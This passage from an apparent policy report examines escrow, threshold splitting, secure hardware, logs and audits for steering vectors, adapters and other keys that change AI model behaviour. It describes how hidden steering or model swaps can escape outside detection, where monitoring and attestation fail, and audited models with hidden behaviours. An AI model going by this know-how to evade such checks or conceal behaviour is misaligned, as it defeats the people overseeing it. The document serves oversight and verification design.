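**Concentrated targets.** If five developers each deposited a virology module with the same laboratory, a thief who broke in would get all five, and would have good reason to spend more effort on the laboratory than on any one developer. The Microsoft theft also shows the danger of keeping old secrets that are no longer needed. A developer that never intends to restore a capability can delete the unlearning delta or module so that nobody can steal it, just as a messaging system with forward secrecy deletes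 its session keys.

**Insider abuse.** Some employees of escrow agents will be vulnerable to bribes, threats or political pressure. Insiders misused Telecom Italia's systems, and an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without permission.

If an American agency held the keys to a model that German hospitals relied on, Germany might ask for its own copies or for a veto, and other governments might do the same. More copies would make a leak more likely, and more vetoes would make it easier to block a legitimate user. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 has already shown customers abroad that another country's government can cut them off.

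**Growth in scope.** Clipper began with telephone calls, and within about a year the NSA had a version for email and computer files. By 2015, officials wanted access to messaging services and smartphones. An institution that started by guarding virology modules could later be pressured to approve changes in how a model discusses an election. Such expansion isn't inevitable, since Clipper was abandoned and the second notice to Apple seems narrower than the first. Expansion is easier to resist if the law lists exactly which capabilities the institution may control.

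**Easy substitutes.** Criminals didn't have to buy Clipper phones, and they don't have to use a model with a locked capability if an unlocked one is about as good. Escrowing a hacking module would protect the public only while open models remained clearly worse at hacking, a period Epoch AI estimates at about half a year.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An escrowed decryption key lets its holder read messages, while most model keys let their holder change what a model will write. Someone who added a biased vector to a popular hosted model could influence millions of people.

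A model key gives its holder power to act, and in that respect it is more like Microsoft's signing key than a Clipper unit key. In 1998, the critics of escrow treated signing keys as a separate case. They said nothing justified giving third parties access to them, even for law enforcement, because a thief could use them to impersonate people. That is a good reason to be wary of giving an outside body copies of keys that can alter a live model.

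A stolen vector for a closed model is harder to use than a stolen unit key, though. A thief with a unit key could decrypt any recorded call from its chip, but a thief with a vector would still have to break into the developer's server to load it. The damage is also easier to stop. A developer can delete the vector and restore the model's behavior for everyone, whereas a message that a spy has read can't be made secret again. Deleting the vector doesn't undo decisions that people already made because of the model's answers.

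Outsiders can also remake many keys for open models, so putting the originals in a vault would cost money and protect nothing. They can't do the same with an 80-bit session key, because it has about a trillion trillion possible values and knowing what the message was about doesn't help them find the right one.

The biggest difference between Clipper and escrow for models is who had power beforehand. Clipper gave the government a way into conversations that only the callers could otherwise have heard. The developer of a closed model can already load any vector, adapter or edit, and its users have no say. Escrow for models could therefore reduce the number of people who can act alone, whereas Clipper increased it.

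The protection an outside body provides depends on what it receives. If it gets only a copy of the key, the developer can still do everything it could before, and thieves have a second place to steal the key from. If the developer needs the outside body's agreement before loading a key, a dishonest executive has to deceive or recruit someone outside the company. The agreement would have to cover everything the developer loads on the server, because a developer with the weights can easily make a new vector that the outside body has never seen.

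Blaze's attack on Clipper worked because the receiving chip could check that an access field had the right form, but not that it contained the right session key. An escrow agent could have the same problem if a developer deposited a harmless vector and ran a different one. The agent could confirm that nobody had altered the deposited file, but would not know whether the live model used it.

The objections about speed and scale are weaker for models. Police wanted answers within two hours and without the target's knowledge, but a laboratory that needs a virology module can usually wait for days and has no reason to hide the request from its own staff. Anthropic already aims to review applications for its Red Team Access in two weeks. A slower process leaves time to check who is asking and makes it practical to store a key offline or split it among several holders. The 2015 report describes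 offline storage and splitting as normal precautions for very valuable secrets and says the police's need for speed ruled them out. This advantage would disappear if an escrow agent had to approve thousands of routine updates a week.

### Which conclusions survive for each kind of key

| Kind of key | Escrow lessons that still apply | Main difference from Clipper |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, adapters and edits for open models | Very few, except for files made from scarce data | Other people can remake them |
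| Vectors, adapters and edits on a closed model | Insider abuse, government demands, growth in scope | The developer already has full control, so a second approval could limit it |
| Unlearning deltas and modules missing from a public model | Concentrated targets, insider abuse, lasting damage from a leak | Skilled outsiders may be able to retrain the capability |
| Modules that stay on a server | Concentrated targets, insider abuse, government demands | The operator can cut off access after a leak |
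| Secret arrangements of public weights | Nearly all of them | The key unlocks a capability, not private messages |

The debate over key escrow is irrelevant to most vectors and adapters for open models. An adapter that a hospital trained on patient records is an exception, because it could reveal something about those patients as well as change a model. Its holder has to worry about theft much as the holder of a decryption key does.

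With a closed model, having the file that alters its behavior matters less than being able to load it. The strongest lessons from key escrow are about insiders and governments, and they apply to the developer as well as to any outside body.

Missing modules and unlearning deltas fall in between. If outsiders can easily retrain the capability, escrow isn't worth its risks. If retraining would require data that only the developer has, a central store of modules becomes the kind of target that critics of escrow warned about in 1997.

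The secret arrangements in Tiered Language Models are the closest match to escrowed cryptographic keys. The list of swaps is small enough to email, and nobody has shown how to find it by fine-tuning. The argument about forward secrecy also applies, because a person can download the locked model today, keep it for years and open it as soon as the list leaks, just as a spy can record encrypted calls and wait for the unit key. An escrow agent would have to keep the list safe for as long as anyone had a copy of the model and the capability was still dangerous.

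## Third-party holders and keys split among several parties

A developer that keeps its own keys can use them without asking anyone, and so can a user who runs an open model. Bringing in a third party can change this, depending largely on what the third party is supposed to do.

### Spare copies, approvals and tests

An outside body could keep a copy of a key for emergencies. If a hospital depended on a small company's adapter and the company went bankrupt, the hospital would still get the adapter file. This protects against loss but not against misuse by the company.

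The third party could instead approve each use. A developer would need its agreement before switching on a virology module for a customer or adding a steering vector to a hosted model. This stops one company, or one employee, from acting alone. It is the hardest arrangement to run, because someone has to be available to judge requests and the developer must be unable to go ahead without approval.

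A third party could also receive a key only for testing. An institute might borrow the virology module for two weeks, measure how much it helps with dangerous work, and then delete its copy. Outsiders would then not have to rely only on the developer's account of what the module can do, though the tester would have no say in what the developer does with it afterward.

### Government AI institutes

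Government institutes are probably the best equipped to test a dangerous key. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, already tests the most advanced models for misuse. These institutes also don't depend on developers' fees, so they can risk displeasing a developer.

It is harder for third-party holders to refuse a government. The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The department's secretary signed the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

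An institute's access to models may also depend on a foreign government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

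A body can survive an interruption like this if it only runs tests, but to approve every use of a key it needs a legal right, which neither institute seems to have. The American testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Independent auditors

A private auditor can hire the same kind of specialists, but the company it audits often pays its fees. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron, approved its accounts, and collapsed along with it. They propose paying evaluators from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. To judge whether a supervisor is independent, they ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

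Auditors can usually warn people but not stop anything. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but say the evaluators also need the authority to halt actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The list would have to include loading a new vector or adapter for auditors to have any control over keys.

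An auditor with that authority could be sued by people harmed by a key it approved, or by a developer whose product it blocked. Its contract would have to protect it when it decides honestly, or it would tend to make whichever decision was cheaper to defend in court.

### Commercial escrow agents

Companies have stored software for each other's customers for decades. The business began with *source code*, the text that programmers write. Customers usually receive a program in a form that runs but is hard to change, so nobody can fix it if the vendor closes. In *source-code escrow*, the vendor deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if certain things happen. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a guide by one such agent, lists the usual release conditions:

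- The vendor becomes insolvent.
- The vendor stops operating.
- The vendor commits a serious breach of the contract.
- The vendor fails to maintain the software after a formal notice.
- A change of ownership puts support at risk.

When the customer asks for a release, the agent tells the vendor and allows time for a dispute before handing over the material. The customer may use it only to keep its own system running, and the vendor still owns it. Another agent offers "mandatory release" wording for customers who can't accept a delay, according to EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services*.

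Escrow services now cover AI models. Escode's *What is software escrow* describes deposits of weights and the training settings needed to rebuild a system. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists fine-tuned versions of a model, which would include an adapter, among the deposits the company accepts. Prices start at $599 a month for one application, plus a $499 setup fee.

Customers who use a model through a provider can't deposit its weights with a third party. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers, for example, has no file to deposit. But someone with an adapter for an open model can deposit the adapter and the base model together.

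Codekeeper suggests extra release conditions for AI, including a steep price rise and the withdrawal of a model without enough time for customers to switch. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers might have wanted the second condition, but OpenAI would have had to agree to it and deposit the weights.

An AI deposit can also pass a check of its files and still be useless because some weights are missing, so Codekeeper's engineers will try to rebuild the system as a test. With a steering vector, they would also need to know which layer to apply it to and how strongly.

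Escrow agents understand storage and contracts but lack expertise in viruses. Their standard release conditions cover a vendor's failure to meet its obligations to a customer, regardless of what the customer will do with the file. An agent can reject a claim that doesn't meet the conditions, but would risk a lawsuit by refusing one that does. Commercial escrow is therefore a poor way to decide who gets a virology module, though it is sensible for keeping a hospital's adapter available.

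### Professional and research bodies

An association of virologists would be much better than an escrow agent at judging whether a laboratory needs the module. It has a reputation to protect and can refuse a request without losing a customer. But some of its members may work for developers or want the module themselves. It might have nobody available at weekends and too little money to defend a refusal in court. Its members' knowledge of viruses would not help it store a file safely.

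### Splitting a secret with Shamir's method

A *threshold scheme* removes the need to trust one holder with the whole key. It splits the key into shares, and a set number of holders must combine theirs to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person splitting it picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

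y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The three holders receive the points at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder A gets (1, 10).
- Holder B gets (2, 2).
- Holder C gets (3, 5).

If A and B meet, they can calculate the slope. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 changes y by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from A's point to x = 0 and get 10 − 3 = 7. A and C, or B and C, also get 7.

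A alone learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, a line with slope 10 would pass through A's point, and if it were 4, a line with slope 6 would. Each of the 11 possible secrets has one slope that fits, and every slope was equally likely, so A's point doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Real systems use a far larger number than 11. To require three holders instead of two, they replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

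Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting a 2-gigabyte set of removable experts directly would require every holder to store 2 gigabytes. It is easier to encrypt the file and split only the 32-byte cryptographic key. Anyone can then store the encrypted file.

The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. Adding 5x to the line above gives 7 + 8x, and the new shares are (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 9). A thief who stole A's old share, (1, 10), last year and steals B's new share, (2, 1), today would get 8 instead of the secret, 7. Refreshing helps only if the holders delete their old shares.

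Splitting a key among several parties protects nothing while a complete copy still exists. Several people can create a random cryptographic key together without any of them seeing the whole key, but whoever computes a vector or trains an adapter normally has a complete copy. If that is the developer, it has to destroy its copy for the split to offer any protection.

### The risks of theft and loss

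Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of having its share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, and that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others. With a two-of-three scheme, a thief needs at least two shares. The chance of exactly two thefts is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance of three is 0.05³, which add up to about 0.7%. The chance of losing the secret is the same, because two lost shares leave only one.

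| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| A complete copy with each of three holders | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Extra copies of a key make loss very unlikely but give thieves more places to try. Splitting a key and requiring every share makes theft harder, but losing a single share makes the key unusable, as happened to a group of cryptographers in 2025.

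In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for its officers and three directors. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to hold the election again.

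Yung had helped to invent several methods for protecting split cryptographic keys, so the accident is hard to blame on a lack of expertise. For the rerun, the association switched to requiring only two of the three trustees and gave them a written procedure, according to Heise's *WTF*. This made another accident much less likely, but it also allowed two trustees to collude without the third, which the original rule had prevented.

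The association could vote again, but a developer that had deleted its own copy of a virology module would have to train a new one. If the developer would rather lose the module forever than see it leak, a three-of-three split may be the better choice.

### Holders who fail together

The risks are higher than the table shows if one event can affect several holders. Suppose all three use the same program to store their shares, and the program has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every share at once. The chance of theft rises from 0.7% to about 2.7% for two of three, and from 0.01% to about 2% for three of three. Adding more holders can't bring it below 2% as long as they all use that program.

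A paper summarized by IACR (2024) found that one of the only references on how election trustees can jointly create a cryptographic key defined an insecure protocol. The Belenios voting system cited the reference but happened not to have the flaw. Trustees who had followed the reference exactly would all have had the same weakness. Holders can reduce this risk by using different software, but each program then needs its own maintenance and checks.

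A shared legal system causes the same problem. If two of the three holders are in the United States, its government could order both to hand over their shares, and the third holder's refusal would make no difference. Clipper had this weakness because both agencies that held shares belonged to the same government.

If the three holders are in different countries and any two shares are enough to recover the secret, no government could obtain the secret or block its release through its own holder alone, but two governments could obtain it by cooperating. If all three shares are required, two cooperating governments would still need the third share, but any one government could block the release. The developer's home country can also order the developer to shut down the service, whoever holds the shares.

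### What splitting can't control

Once the holders have combined their shares, the operator has the whole key. To calculate an answer, the computer needs the unencrypted numbers in the weights and in any vector or adapter it applies. Computers can in theory calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) reports that this was still too slow for AI models in June 2025.

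Some cryptographic systems let several holders sign a document together without ever assembling the signing key, so the holders must cooperate again for each new signature.

The threshold scheme controls whether the developer gets a vector, but not how the developer uses it. For example, three bodies might agree that the developer may use a vector on one customer's requests for a month, at a strength of 0.5. After they release it, the developer's staff could copy the file, raise the strength, apply it to other customers or keep it running for a year.

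### What secure hardware adds

Some chips can run a program in protected memory that the computer's owner can't read. They can also produce attestation, signed evidence of what is running. NVIDIA has published a design that uses such chips to run a developer's closed model on a customer's own machines, so that the customer never sees the weights and the developer never sees the customer's data. Its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* works roughly like this:

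1. The developer encrypts the model, builds the software that will run it, and writes a policy on which software and hardware may receive the cryptographic key.
2. The customer's staff start that software in protected memory.
3. A separate program, the verifier, sends a random number. The hardware replies with signed evidence of its state that includes this number, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
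4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and rejects unapproved software or disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key-release service sends the cryptographic key to the protected memory, where the software decrypts the model and starts answering requests.

The protection costs little speed. NVIDIA measured performance of up to 98% of normal.

Several parties could adapt this design for a steering vector. They would encrypt the vector, split the cryptographic key among themselves, and release their shares only to software that they had all inspected. The software would apply the vector only for one approved customer, at a strength of no more than 0.5, and until the end of the month. It would also reject every other vector. The holders would then control how the developer used the vector, as well as whether the developer had access to it.

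NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the hardware does not protect against, including bugs in the software, malicious software supplied by the developer, physical attacks on the machine, and *side channels*, which are clues such as timing that reveal something about a hidden calculation. The operator can also turn the machine off. In its *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere also accepts side channels and deep physical access as remaining risks of its own system.

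A dishonest administrator of the key-release service is also on NVIDIA's list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the release policy can add a rule that lets them decrypt the model. If three bodies have to approve a release but one engineer can change the policy, that engineer can bypass all three. A change to the policy should therefore need at least as many approvals as a release.

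The same problem arises if one party builds the protected software, since it could add a hidden function that the others wouldn't see in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's solution is for each party to build the program from the same source code and check that the results match exactly. This works only if the build process produces identical results for everyone, which takes some effort to arrange. The parties also depend on the same chipmaker, so tampering with its hardware could expose them all.

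None of this restrains a developer that has another copy of the weights on an ordinary server, where it can run the model with any vector it likes. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights in protected memory from the start of training, so that even the developer can't read them directly. That would prevent the developer from keeping an unprotected copy, but would also make ordinary research on the model much more awkward.

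### The case for several independent vetoes

A threshold scheme doesn't ensure that its keyholders judge requests independently. Three holders appointed by the same minister might approve everything. The stronger proposal is to choose holders from several bodies, with different employers and sources of funding, and let each body refuse a change.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to move faster than any of them thinks is wise, and that nobody can refuse. Developers build the systems, evaluators can check them but not stop them, and governments can act only inside their own borders. They compare the alternative, in which any one of several bodies could refuse, to a rocket launch that a "no-go" from any station can hold. Each body would be hard to influence in a different way. A bribe that worked on an auditor wouldn't help with a government institute, and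 a minister who could instruct the institute couldn't instruct a foreign university.

Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. The paper's evidence is mostly historical. It collects fifty older mechanisms for checking power, such as juries and bank supervisors, and describes them as "principles, not proof".

A third party that holds a veto but is afraid to use it is no better than an observer. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, when the bank collapsed in 2023.

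Requiring approval from several parties can delay changes. If three bodies each take two weeks and work one after another, a laboratory waits six weeks for its module. Reviewing the request at the same time would cut the wait to two weeks, but some changes are more urgent than that. When GPT-4o began encouraging self-harm, OpenAI had to restore the old version quickly. One answer is to require several approvals to switch a change on but only one to switch it off.

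That rule has its own drawback, because somebody could switch off a change that a hospital depends on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit an emergency stop to a short period, let only an independent body extend it, and give the developer a fast appeal.

**Deadlock.** A holder who refuses a request has the same effect as one who has lost their share of the key. If five bodies must all approve, and each independently approves 95% of legitimate requests, only 77% of those requests will pass. Requiring any three of the five to approve would let almost all of them through, but it would also remove each body's veto, which was meant to let any one of them stop a release that the others want.

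Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that a developer facing an expensive refusal could withdraw or move the work to another country. They think lasting oversight will need a law. Even a law would do little about an open model, because there is no company where a supervisor could be placed.

Splitting approval among several parties can diffuse blame. When five bodies approve a harmful key, each can say that it relied on the other four. They might also hand the checking back to the company, as the American aviation regulator did when it let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people.

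Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own each important decision, with a record of who objected and why. This makes it harder for people to avoid responsibility for a committee's decision, but too much personal blame can distort decisions. A surgeon can lower his death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, an official who is punished only for approving harmful keys has reason to refuse useful ones, so any review would have to count wrongful refusals as mistakes too.

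## Records, verification and legal responsibility

A named person can be held responsible for a decision about a key only if someone can later show which keys were in use. This can be very difficult with a steering vector, because a provider can add it while the model runs, and comparing the model's weights with the originals won't reveal it.

### The attribution problem

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, August 2026) gives a formal account of this problem. Besides its weights, a chatbot has hidden instructions, documents that the software looks up, steering vectors, and settings that change the probability of each word. Outsiders see only the finished text, which may reflect any of these.

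Suppose someone asks a pharmacy's chatbot for a painkiller. The model's weights give brand A a 50% chance of being recommended, brand B 30% and brand C 20%. The provider wants brand C to come up 60% of the time, so its software multiplies C's probability by 3 and halves the other two, giving 25%, 15% and 60%. Another company could train a model's weights to produce those percentages without any adjustment. The two chatbots would recommend the brands at the same rates, so no one could tell them apart by asking questions, however many they asked.

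Camargo proves that a provider can produce any set of word probabilities this way, as long as the model gives every desired word at least some chance. The multiplier for each word is the probability the provider wants divided by the one the model gives. A steering vector is less precise, but the bias it produces could also come from training or a hidden prompt. With either method, outsiders who detect a change in a chatbot don't know which part of it changed.

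The paper's three main scenarios are hypothetical. In one, a government requires chatbots to favor its framing of political topics. In another, a company adjusts the strength of its persuasion to each user. In the third, the painkiller case, a company sells influence over what looks like neutral advice, which Camargo calls *probability placement*. Camargo does not claim that any major provider does these things, but the methods exist. Some companies already adjust word probabilities on a large scale to watermark their models' text, and Anthropic planned to use hidden steering vectors on some requests to Fable 5, for a different purpose.

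### Logs of key use

The most direct remedy is to record every use of a key. A useful entry would identify the key file by its hash and give the layer, the strength, the requests it affected, the start and end times, and the people who loaded and approved it.

An ordinary log is weak evidence, because the staff it incriminates may be able to edit it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes an *append-only* log, designed for the tools that language models use, that makes such edits detectable. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. Changing, deleting or reordering old entries changes the root. If an outside body already has yesterday's root, the company can't secretly rewrite yesterday's entries. Checking that one entry belongs to a log of a million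 entries takes only about 20 hashes.

This works only if the company regularly gives the log's roots to outsiders who keep them. The log also can't show a vector that someone loaded without logging it. To rule that out, the server's software has to reject any key that isn't in the log, and outsiders need evidence that the server is running that software.

### Attesting the running system

Attestation can supply this evidence. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested it on an arrangement with three parties who don't trust one another. A client has confidential prompts, a specialist firm owns a private adapter, and a cloud company runs the computer. The client and the firm separately check the hardware's signed evidence before the firm sends the key that decrypts its adapter and the client sends its prompts. Both then know that the approved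 software will combine the approved model with that adapter, and that the cloud company can't read the prompts or the adapter.

The protected system gave replies identical to an unprotected one's in every test, on three models with up to 8 billion weights. On the larger of two machines, the protection added about a quarter of a second per request. Most of the delay came from running the models on an ordinary processor, where the largest took 11 seconds per request. A protected graphics chip generated text about 37 times faster, but the researchers had not yet combined it with the two-party check.

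During the tests, an automatic update changed three entries in one machine's startup menu, and the verifier withheld the adapter's cryptographic key. The check should work this way, but it also means routine maintenance can stop a service until everyone approves the new version.

The added computing time depends on how often the system produces evidence. In *PAL\*M* (2026), a proof for a single prompt added 43% to 64%, while a proof for a whole session added 4% to 11%.

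*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is harmless, so someone still has to inspect the source. The attestation must also cover any vectors the program loads. Camargo proposes that the server sign a timestamped statement containing hashes of the weights, the steering rules, the sampling settings and the code. Customers could then see when the steering rules changed, and an authorized auditor could read the rules themselves.

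A company can also link an audit to a model's weights without revealing the weights to customers. In one design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), auditing software tests the model inside protected hardware and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. Later, an open-source server attests that it has loaded weights with the same hash. This shows customers that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

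*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but a company can replace a model and keep its name. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model several times. Six of the nine also had terms that restricted benchmarking or could otherwise discourage independent tests.

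### Outside tests for a changed model

Outsiders can test a hosted model for changes without the provider's help. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages over many requests to detect a shift too large to be chance.

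Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, revealed word probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a test that detects changes to a model using only the first word of each reply. The test searches for prompts where the two most likely first words have almost exactly the same probability. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break this tie, so one of the words stops appearing.

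The table compares both tests with two older ones. The score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tie test's score comes from the later study, which used a slightly different set of models.

| Test | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after the letter "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |
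| Prompts with tied first words | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The probability test flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 services over about four months. Most involved open models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. When the researchers asked some providers to explain, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The tie test flagged changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

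LoRA adapters were the hardest change for the probability test to detect. On one small model, a single step of LoRA training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

These tests can also miss hidden steering for simpler reasons. They detect changes, so they won't detect a vector the provider has applied since the first day. A vector that acts only on certain customers or subjects wouldn't affect the reply to "x". Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 would have affected so few requests that a test on random prompts would almost certainly have missed it.

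A related test checks whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) detected when 10% of replies came from a substitute model, using a few hundred requests that cost a few cents and took a few minutes of computing. Its false alarm rate stayed within the set limit on all 26 honest services. None of these tests can identify the cause of a change, so investigators can best use them to decide when to ask for the log.

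### Proofs that keep the adapter secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) uses such proofs for an adapter whose owner wants to be paid before handing it over. The buyer runs the public model and, at each weight matrix that has an adapter, sends the current activations to the owner, who returns the adapter's contribution. Afterwards, the owner supplies proofs that these contributions came from the declared adapter.

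The buyer can check the proof for one pair of adapter matrices in a second or two, but generating it takes longer. For a 70-billion-weight model with 80 pairs, setup and proof took an average of about 100 seconds per pair, or more than two hours for all of them in sequence. The test input was only three texts of five tokens each. The method doesn't prove that the buyer's side of the calculation was correct, so an outsider can't use it to verify a complete answer. It also wouldn't detect a hidden trigger in an adapter.

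*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a separate system with nearly the same name, proves that an adapter's training followed the declared steps. Each step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove and under 4 seconds to check. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, not counting the cryptographic commitments that fix the data and weights in advance. The proof would show that nobody swapped the data during training, but not that the data was clean.

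A proof that an answer came only from certain weights would rule out a hidden vector, which no outside test can do. Generating such proofs has been too slow for everyday use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needed about 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model. But the survey also lists a commercial system that proves 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one chip. If that speed carries over to larger models, proofs could become practical for high-stakes answers.

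### Audits with internal access

An auditor inside the company can read the serving software, list every vector and adapter, and run the model with each one switched on and off. This answers the attribution question directly, if the company shows the auditor everything.

Tools that act on a model's internals also help when nobody has recorded what the model was trained to do. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a test on Llama 3.3 70B models from AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviors. An AI investigator identified between 42% and 44% of the behaviors without steering, and between 83% and 91% with a vector that pushed the models toward honesty. AuditBench's own honesty vector hadn't helped, so the quality of the tool matters as much as access.

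An auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion about what a vector does. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. Auditors usually compare such a vector with random ones, and if it has a much larger effect, they conclude that it works through the concept in its name.

Luo and colleagues tested 960 other vectors, scaling each to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. Random vectors, which are almost at right angles to the original, produced 26.5% of its effect on average. Vectors that pointed only loosely the same way, with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original, produced 73%. The original had a larger effect than every random vector, but this doesn't show that it is the only direction that would work or that its label is right.

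A stricter comparison uses vectors rebuilt from the same pairs of texts after randomly reversing some of the pairs, which is supposed to remove the concept. But if the differences between the paired texts lie close to one line, the rebuilt vector often stays close to that line too. A quarter of the 320 rebuilt vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 to the original. Four of them had a larger effect than the original, which was enough for the original to fail this comparison.

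Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors on two models, with two ways of scoring each, using questions where the user was wrong and matching questions where the user was right. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. This suggests that the models had become more inclined to contradict people, not more truthful. Auditors who tested only the questions where the user was wrong would have counted all four cases as successes.

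The AI judge's scores also agreed too poorly with those of three human raters to meet the study's standard. The detailed comparison of 960 vectors covers one behavior at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. An auditor can still run the check with correct users on any vector.

### One complaint, with and without a log

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends brand C, which contains ibuprofen, to a woman who takes blood thinners, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding. She complains in early April. One company trained the model, a cloud company hosts it, and the pharmacy built the chatbot.

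Without a log, an investigator repeats the woman's question 200 times and gets brand C in 60% of the replies, while the developer gets 20% from the original model. Something has changed the recommendations, but it could be the pharmacy's prompt, a document, an adapter or a vector. The cloud company shows that the weights match the original, but that doesn't rule out steering. Each company can plausibly blame another. If someone removed the vector at the end of March, the investigator also gets 20%, and the woman's only evidence is a screenshot.

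**With a log**, the investigator finds a March 3 entry showing that an employee of the cloud company loaded a steering vector for this chatbot at the request of the pharmacy's marketing manager. A product manager at the cloud company approved it, and the vector ran until March 31. If the company has kept the file, the investigator can match it to the hash in the log and run the model with and without the vector. Brand C comes up 60% of the time with it and 20% without it.

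Those figures imply that the vector caused about two-thirds of the recommendations for brand C. Nobody can be certain whether hers was one of them, but civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The log also shows that the developer had no part in the change and so was not responsible for it.

A log only identifies accounts, and somebody may have stolen a login, so the investigator also has to check who was using each account. Responsibility also depends on what each person should have done. The marketing manager asked for the bias, the product manager approved it without a safety test, and whoever designed the chatbot never made it ask about other medicines.

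### Logging without keeping every conversation

A log of key use doesn't need to include conversations. In the pharmacy case, the entry had to list only the vector, the chatbot and the dates. Even so, an adapter named after an HIV clinic could reveal something about everyone whose requests used it, so outsiders should see codes instead of adapter names.

Linking a key to a particular answer requires a record for each request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) suggests a receipt that shows which model the customer asked for and which one answered. The provider could black out sensitive details but would have to say that it had done so and why. The receipt could also list the hash of any vector or adapter used.

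*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) shows that a company relaying requests between a customer and a model need not keep the text. The paper's relay passed 30 live requests to a model and gave the customer a signed record of each, without storing prompts, replies or passwords. The security check took about 5 milliseconds per session. The customer can keep the conversation and produce it later with the signed record.

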